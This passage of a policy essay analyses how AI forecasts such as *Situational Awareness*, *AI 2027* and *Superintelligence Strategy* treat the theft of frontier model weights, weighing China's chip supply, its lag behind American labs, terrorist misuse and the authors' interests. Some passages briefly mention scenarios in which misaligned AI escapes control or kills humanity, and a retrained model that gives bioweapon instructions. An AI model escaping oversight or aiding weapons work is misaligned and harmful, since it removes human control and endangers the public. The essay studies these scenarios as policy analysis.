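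The evidence gives less support to the scenario's assumption that China would pool its chips. Horinger has at most about 4 percent of the Chinese total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, compared with 40 percent at the DeepCent site in the story, though other Chinese sites may be larger. OpenBrain's 20 percent share may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the developers of the leading models use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding it faster than the industry as a whole. If both projects are smaller than in the story, the ratio between their sizes could still be about right.

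China's chip shortage depends partly on American policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Smuggling adds less. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smugglers are unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the big American cloud companies.

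Having to use Chinese chips could also delay a thief. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. An American model would have to be adapted to run well on Huawei's hardware. A thief with enough smuggled Nvidia chips could avoid most of that work, so *d* might be a few weeks for a small number of copies and many months for a national research effort.

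The date of the theft also matters. The AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls poorly, and agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late. Aschenbrenner's premise may therefore be wrong for a theft in 2027 but right for one in 2032, which could put China ahead because it might by then have the chips to improve the stolen model faster than its owner could.

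### How far behind China is

The other main input is the lead before the theft. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to nine:

- In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported.
- In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.
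- In December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that this model had caught up with a closed American one within 93 days, but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

How Chinese models compare with American ones depends on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking based on users' preferences, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead once estimated at six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, the American and British governments' testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of hacking ability in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).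 The hacking assessment is the more relevant of the two for a state that wants to use a stolen model in cyberattacks.

The estimated gap also depends on how the months are counted. A Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in ability, and the gap looks longer when dated from the weaker, older American model than from the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and compare the lines, but admits that this hides sudden changes.

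These estimates all compare released models, but the thief in *AI 2027* takes a model that OpenBrain has not released and is using internally. If a company uses its best model internally for several months before releasing it, the thief gains those months as well.

A steady gap also complicates the worked example. If Chinese models stay about six months behind year after year, Chinese companies are advancing as fast as American ones, and *r* is about 1 despite their shortage of chips. Distillation, published research and hiring could all explain this. A thief advancing at that pace would keep its gain from a theft instead of losing it month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues' figure of one half is therefore a forecast about a later time, when the leader's best models do much of the research and outsiders cannot buy access to them. Current gaps are weak evidence about whether that forecast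 is right.

Policies that lengthen the American lead make theft more rewarding. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. At the delay and pace in the worked example, a theft saves 2.5 months for a country that is three months behind and 8.5 months for one that is nine months behind. One theft could also erase nearly all of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thought such policies could produce. A government that cracks down on distillation should therefore expect more attempts to steal model weights, though this is no reason to tolerate distillation.

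### What a terrorist group would gain

The formula does not apply to a terrorist group, which is not trying to build the next model and so does not care how far behind it is. It cares whether the model can help with one particular attack, and a model that its owner replaced long ago may be good enough for that.

The group would also need few chips. At RAND's upper estimate, a million tokens of advice would cost $5. The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker here than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because chip controls that can keep a small group from training a powerful model can hardly keep it from running a few copies of a stolen one. The group is more likely to be limited by other needs, such as laboratory skills, materials and a place to work unnoticed.

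In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells the public a smaller model called Agent-3-mini. When outside evaluators retrain it on published biological data, it gives amateurs detailed instructions for designing a bioweapon. As long as the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, its safeguards keep terrorists from getting much use out of it. The government in the story thinks that if terrorists got the weights, there would be a significant chance that they would destroy civilization.

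A stolen model could be valuable to a small state with a weapons program, even one with almost no AI industry. Aschenbrenner thought North Korea's bioweapons work was probably limited mainly by what its small circle of top scientists could do. A stolen model could supply the missing expertise even if North Korea never improved the model.

A stolen model gives any of these thieves an advantage only until someone publishes a model with the same abilities. If GLM-5.2's four-month lag in hacking is typical, keeping a new American model away from terrorists gives defenders about four months to prepare, plus any time the company held the model back before release.

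## What each treatment of theft shows about its authors' assumptions

The value of a stolen model depends on the pace of AI research, the supply of chips and what the thief wants, and most authors have views on these before they address theft. The table compares the works on five such assumptions. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. An (s) marks an assumption the authors state, in the work or when discussing it elsewhere, and an (i) marks one inferred from the rest of the work. Özcan and colleagues present their five scenarios as alternatives, so the rows for those scenarios describe the world in each story, which the authors may not expect.

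| Work and its treatment of theft | Takeoff | Chief danger | Preferred order | Trust in government | Weight given to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: China steals unless the government secures the labs | About a year (s) | A close race with China (s) | An American-led alliance of democracies (s) | Limited, but more than in startups (s) | Medium; China can build enough (s) |
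| *America's Superintelligence Project*: China is already inside the labs | Fast (i) | China, and loss of control (s) | American lead (i) | Needed for security, poor at daily management (s) | High (i) |
| *AI 2027*: one theft | Months (s) | Misaligned AI (i) | A leader able to slow down (i) | Mixed (i) | High (s) |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*: two thefts | Months (i) | Misaligned AI (i) | None clear (i) | Mixed (i) | High (i) |
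| *Superintelligence Strategy*: superpowers can steal, terrorists must not | Months or years (s) | A state that dominates or loses control; terrorists (s) | Several powers in balance (s) | Fairly high (s) | High (s) |
| Anthropic's essay on 2028: distillation and evasion of chip controls | Fast (i) | Authoritarian states (s) | Democracies lead (s) | Medium (i) | High (s) |
| *Arms Race*: one theft | Moderate (i) | War between states (s) | None chosen (i) | Low (i) | Medium (i) |
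| *Take-off*: no theft | Fast (s) | Misaligned AI (i) | None chosen (i) | Low (i) | Medium (i) |
| *Big AI*: no theft of weights by a state | Slow (i) | Powerful companies (i) | None chosen (i) | Low (i) | High (s) |
| *Diplomacy*: one failed theft | Moderate (i) | AI that escapes control (i) | None chosen (i) | High (i) | Low (i) |
| *The Plateau*: no theft | Progress may stall (s) | Criminals with open models (i) | None chosen (i) | Medium (i) | Low (i) |
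| *AI as Normal Technology*: one passing mention | Decades (s) | Damage done through institutions (s) | Many holders of capable AI (s) | Good for building defenses, poor at restricting AI (i) | Low (s) |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*: no mention | No sudden jump needed (s) | Institutions that stop needing people (s) | International coordination (s) | Low (i) | Low (i) |

### Which assumptions go with theft

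Works that predict a fast takeoff usually cover theft too. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks all expected AI to speed up its own development, and all three took the theft of model weights seriously. *Take-off*, by Özcan and colleagues, is an exception because it has an intelligence explosion and no theft. Their *Arms Race* includes a theft even though AI progresses more slowly. A fast takeoff makes a stolen model more valuable, but a theft scenario also needs a state that wants the model and cannot easily get an equal one.

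Authors whose greatest fear is a rival state usually include theft or some other form of copying. *AI 2027* also includes theft, although its worst ending comes from misaligned AI, which could kill everyone even if China stole nothing. In that scenario, the theft helps explain why OpenBrain's leaders do not stop in time. Theft therefore matters to authors who think a close race makes the danger worse, whatever the danger is. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that would happen whether or not the race was close.

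Of the writers covered here, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree most about protecting weights, but both expected an intelligence explosion, thought the labs insecure and considered superintelligence a decisive weapon. They differ on who should hold power afterwards. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner called a treaty on safety "fanciful", because any country could break it by racing ahead, and hoped that an alliance of democracies would use a healthy lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks described this kind of plan as one in which the United States gets "to tell all the other countries what to do", and he expected other states to prevent it.

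Their views on theft nearly follow from this. A country that must stay far ahead has to protect its best model from theft, while a balance among several powers can survive one. But the reasoning may have gone the other way. Hendrycks also said that the contest had become much closer since the previous year, so no one could count on a large lead, and that security against a superpower was not very tractable. Someone who believes that no lead can last has good reason to prefer a balance. The published texts do not show which belief came first.

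Trust in government is a poor guide to whether a writer supports a government AI project. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology. He recalled that American officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only about $6,000 for early atomic research and ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He still preferred the government to a startup, partly because courts, elections and the military chain of command have long restrained power. Hendrycks said he was very optimistic about the Trump administration's competence on the geopolitics of AI, but he opposed a government project.

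Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about what security rules researchers would accept. Hendrycks thought that requiring clearances and secure rooms would drive away much of the workforce, and pointed out that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading labs. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location because they would see it as their duty. Thiergart shares Hendrycks's doubts about guarded sites in the desert but is trying to make SL5 possible. Labs could test what researchers would accept by asking staff to work under stricter rules for a few months before a crisis.

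Authors' assumptions about chips affect how much they think a theft would change more than whether they expect one. Kokotajlo thought China would be short of chips and Aschenbrenner did not, yet theft is central to both accounts. Hendrycks considered the United States and China roughly tied in models and data, with chips as the main American advantage. He said many forecasters gave at least a 20 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, before the end of the decade. On that view, the United States could lose more from an invasion of Taiwan than from the theft of any model.

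A sixth assumption, about whether a government will think the leading model worth an all-out operation, matches the treatment of theft better than any column in the table. Özcan and colleagues wrote one story in which both great powers think so, and it is the only one of the five with a successful theft. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo each expected Chinese leaders to reach this view within about two years of publication. The match is partly built in, because assuming that China will make stealing the model a top priority already supplies the motive for a theft. The assumption is still separate from whether the theft succeeds, because a determined state can fail, as one does in *Diplomacy*.

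### How many independent opinions there are

The thirteen rows come from only eight groups of authors, so a neat pattern may be luck. If each of the five assumptions were a coin toss unrelated to theft, there would be about a 31 percent chance that at least one of them matched the treatment of theft, in either direction, in seven or more of the eight groups. A pattern with a single exception is therefore weak evidence that an assumption produces a particular treatment of theft.

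The groups also know one another's work. The AI Futures Project thanked Thiergart and David Abecassis, the MIRI critic of mutual sabotage, for early ideas on *AI 2027*, and Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of the story. The many people who commented on drafts include Greenblatt, Delaney, Daan Juijn (a co-author of the scenarios that contain *Arms Race*) and Carl Shulman (whom Aschenbrenner hired as research director of his hedge fund).

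This may explain why *Arms Race* resembles *AI 2027* so closely, down to China's belief that it will get only one chance. The resemblance would be some evidence that the plot is plausible if the two groups reached it separately, but almost none if one group borrowed it from the other's draft or both took it from the same conversations. The acknowledgments show only that the groups were in contact.

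### Plot, audience and drafting

The needs of a story do not explain why theft appears in these works. Theft is a convenient turning point because it has a date, a villain and consequences, but Özcan and colleagues found others for their remaining stories, including a model that escapes, a threat by American companies to leave Europe and the publication of a model's weights. Aschenbrenner also predicted theft, though he was not writing a story.

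The victims in *AI 2027* and *Arms Race* may notice so quickly because a theft that nobody notices gives the characters nothing to react to, though the specialists whom Dean polled thought early detection slightly less likely than not. A story can include an undetected theft, as the AI Futures Project's later scenario does by telling the reader about one that OpenBrain misses, but it takes more work.

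Another possible explanation is that an essay meant for Washington needs a threat. Fortune's Sharon Goldman thought Aschenbrenner wanted *Situational Awareness* to do for AI what George Kennan's 1946 "Long Telegram" did for US policy toward the Soviet Union. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI while Aschenbrenner was there, told her he expected a general or security official to read it and conclude that the government had to act. Hendrycks also wanted to reach officials. He told Frazier and colleagues that he hoped to have a strategy "lying around" when AI became urgent, and that he had just been discussing it in Washington.

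One of these two essays argues that the government should do almost anything to prevent Chinese theft, and the other argues against trying. Their shared audience can explain why both begin with national security, but not why they disagree about protecting the weights. Aschenbrenner had also complained about foreign theft in a memo at OpenAI before he wrote for the public.

Some details are accidents of drafting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and "because it would be annoying to change." Other members, including Alexander, had later medians. He suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

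In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 soon after OpenBrain builds it, so the date of the theft depends on the date of the intelligence explosion. February 2027 was therefore early even by the group's own estimates, and whether a theft happens that month should not be the main test of the theft forecast. The number of thefts was also close to arbitrary, because Dean called the decision not to include another a "toss up". Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, so some of the vivid details may come more from him than from the forecast. But the group defended its decision to include a theft at all with a supplement and two polls.

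### Posts and interests

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before he published the essay. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice. He thought the real reason was his memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient." OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing and disagreed with many of his claims about its security.

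Aschenbrenner had seen the company's security from the inside, which makes him a better witness than most, but he also had a personal reason to want the public to agree with the memo. Harris and Harris heard similar complaints from other people inside the labs, so the criticism does not depend on his grievance alone. However, their sources are anonymous, and some may have had grievances too.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, when he published the essay. Its first backers included the investor Nat Friedman and the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that would benefit from AI construction, and by March 2026 its largest holding was Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, according to Fortune (2026). Investors who believed the essay's forecasts about speed, chips and electricity had good reason to buy the same shares.

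Theft added little to that sales pitch, because power companies and chipmakers profit from a building boom whether or not China steals the models. Fear of theft might lead a government to spend more, but the fund did not need that spending. His financial interest is therefore more of a reason to be careful with his chapters on growth than with his chapter on security.

Aschenbrenner's investments do suggest that he believed his forecasts. Fortune (2026) cited a report that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's capital, and someone who only wanted to sell a story would probably have borrowed less. The fund had to sell most of its public shares when AI stocks fell in July 2026, and it lost 65 percent in the third quarter. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that he still expected superintelligence in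 2028. His sincerity does not show that his forecasts were right, and he was betting on the pace of AI construction, not on espionage.

His interests have since changed. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, in November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that he had expected to merge into a government-led project. If he argued for strict state control of the labs now, the argument would be more credible because such control might reduce the value of that stake.

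Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also had ties to the industry. Schmidt had run Google, and Wang was still running Scale AI when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced the paper. Hendrycks advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project and did not ask companies to keep out superpowers. Both positions suited companies that wanted to stay independent and avoid the cost of SL5.

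Hendrycks's other views suited AI companies less. He wanted them to report their models' abilities to the government, and he thought the courts should hold them accountable for harm done by AI agents. He thought much of their published safety work made little difference, because competition for money and chips determined most of what they did. He also put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at about 50 percent, down from 80 percent some years earlier. These views gave him strong reasons to want rivals to hold back each other's superintelligence projects, whatever xAI would prefer. Wang had a more direct commercial interest, since his company sold data to AI developers, but the paper does not separate his views from those of his co-authors.

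The AI Futures Project's scenario is more likely to be biased by its members' convictions than by their financial interests. The project is a nonprofit that depends on donations. Its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic, but a story in which AI may kill almost everyone would be an unusual way to promote an AI company. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute, and Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group for AI safety and worked at MIRI. People who already believe that racing makes AI dangerous will find a theft useful in a story, because it gives the characters a reason to race.

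*AI 2027* also drew on more than a dozen of the project's own games, played by hundreds of people before its release. The version the project now runs starts with the weights already in Chinese hands. If the earlier games started the same way, the scenario was partly based on players' reactions to a theft that the designers had assumed. Players may also have learned to see a stolen model as the normal starting point. But the project invited criticism. It offered $100 for each error a reader found, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

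Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) applies the interests argument to the whole industry, describing the contest with China as a convenient shield against attempts to limit technology companies' power. The argument fits Anthropic's essay fairly well, because the company would gain commercially from the measures it recommends against Chinese labs. It doesn't explain Aschenbrenner's chapter on security well, because he wanted the state to vet researchers, watch them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave, which few companies would choose to avoid regulation.

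Such interests can show where to check an argument more carefully, but they cannot show that it is wrong. The authors' views on who should lead explain their treatment of theft better than these interests do. Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner both had money or colleagues in the industry, yet they disagreed about whether to keep China out.

### What each treatment asks governments to do

Aschenbrenner concluded from the threat of theft that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", and he expected the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to help bring it about. The project would not have to nationalize any companies. He imagined the labs and cloud companies working with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, after a nominally voluntary merger. Allies such as Britain and Japan would join, and other countries would get the peaceful benefits if they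 gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Theft was only one of his reasons. He also wanted elected officials to control a weapon that a company's chief executive might otherwise use to seize power, and he thought competition would lead private labs to cut corners on safety. Those arguments would remain even if cheap security could stop every spy. Harris and Harris, who proposed a looser partnership, noted that a US congressional commission on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

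The US government had not adopted the plan by May 2026. Dubach found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used emergency production powers for such a project, though some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028. Governments had become more involved with AI companies, but not in response to stolen weights. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) reported that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from government use because the company would not allow its models to be used for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. It also reported that China had forbidden two founders of the AI company Manus to leave the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. The closest thing to Aschenbrenner's trigger was the September advisory on distillation, which told companies to watch suspicious accounts.

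Hendrycks and colleagues wanted companies to guard against terrorists and insiders, and states to deter one another. In the interview, Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed flights over their territory to reassure one another, as a model for making rival projects more visible. He thought a company could test a model for catastrophic misuse in about a week before releasing it. He also wanted governments to build chip factories outside Taiwan and to know where advanced chips are, which he considered realistic because each chip costs $30,000 or more. He would put the money that Aschenbrenner would spend on keeping China out into factories instead.

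*AI 2027* contains no such program, but its plot implies some advice. The American government asks for better security only after it has seen what Agent-2 can do, which is too late. A government that wants the option to pause later would have to secure the weights before there is a model worth stealing. Security alone would not be enough, because OpenBrain's leaders would still have to use the extra time to check their AI.

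Anthropic describes rivals that stay close by distilling American models and evading chip controls, so it proposes enforcing the controls and stopping the distillation. The company wrote that the main task for the United States and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage. This policy requires neither a government project nor threats of sabotage, but it leaves a determined spy with more to gain from stealing a model.

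Authors who leave theft out do not call for state-run labs or deterrence. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, and Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep their influence over institutions. Their advice would be almost as useful if China stole a model tomorrow, so resilience is the safest choice for a government that does not know which forecast to believe. Resilience would do much less about the loss of a military lead, which worries Aschenbrenner most.

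### The race objection

Critics say that stories of theft encourage the race they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. It draws on Nathan Sears's argument that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of the safety of humanity. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, also criticize the idea of a contest that one country wins outright. Aaronson worried that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI would use Aschenbrenner's essay to justify doing so, even if he disagreed with them. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the race will come anyway, and that theft makes it worse by using up the lead that would leave time for safety. This is a good argument for protecting the labs, since a leader that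 is not afraid of losing its model has less reason to rush, but it does not justify telling officials that the United States must win at all costs. A reader could take that message as a reason to build faster and leave security for later. *AI 2027* is less open to the objection because in that story the decision to keep racing leads to human extinction, but an official who stopped reading before the end could still take the Chinese theft as a reason to retaliate.
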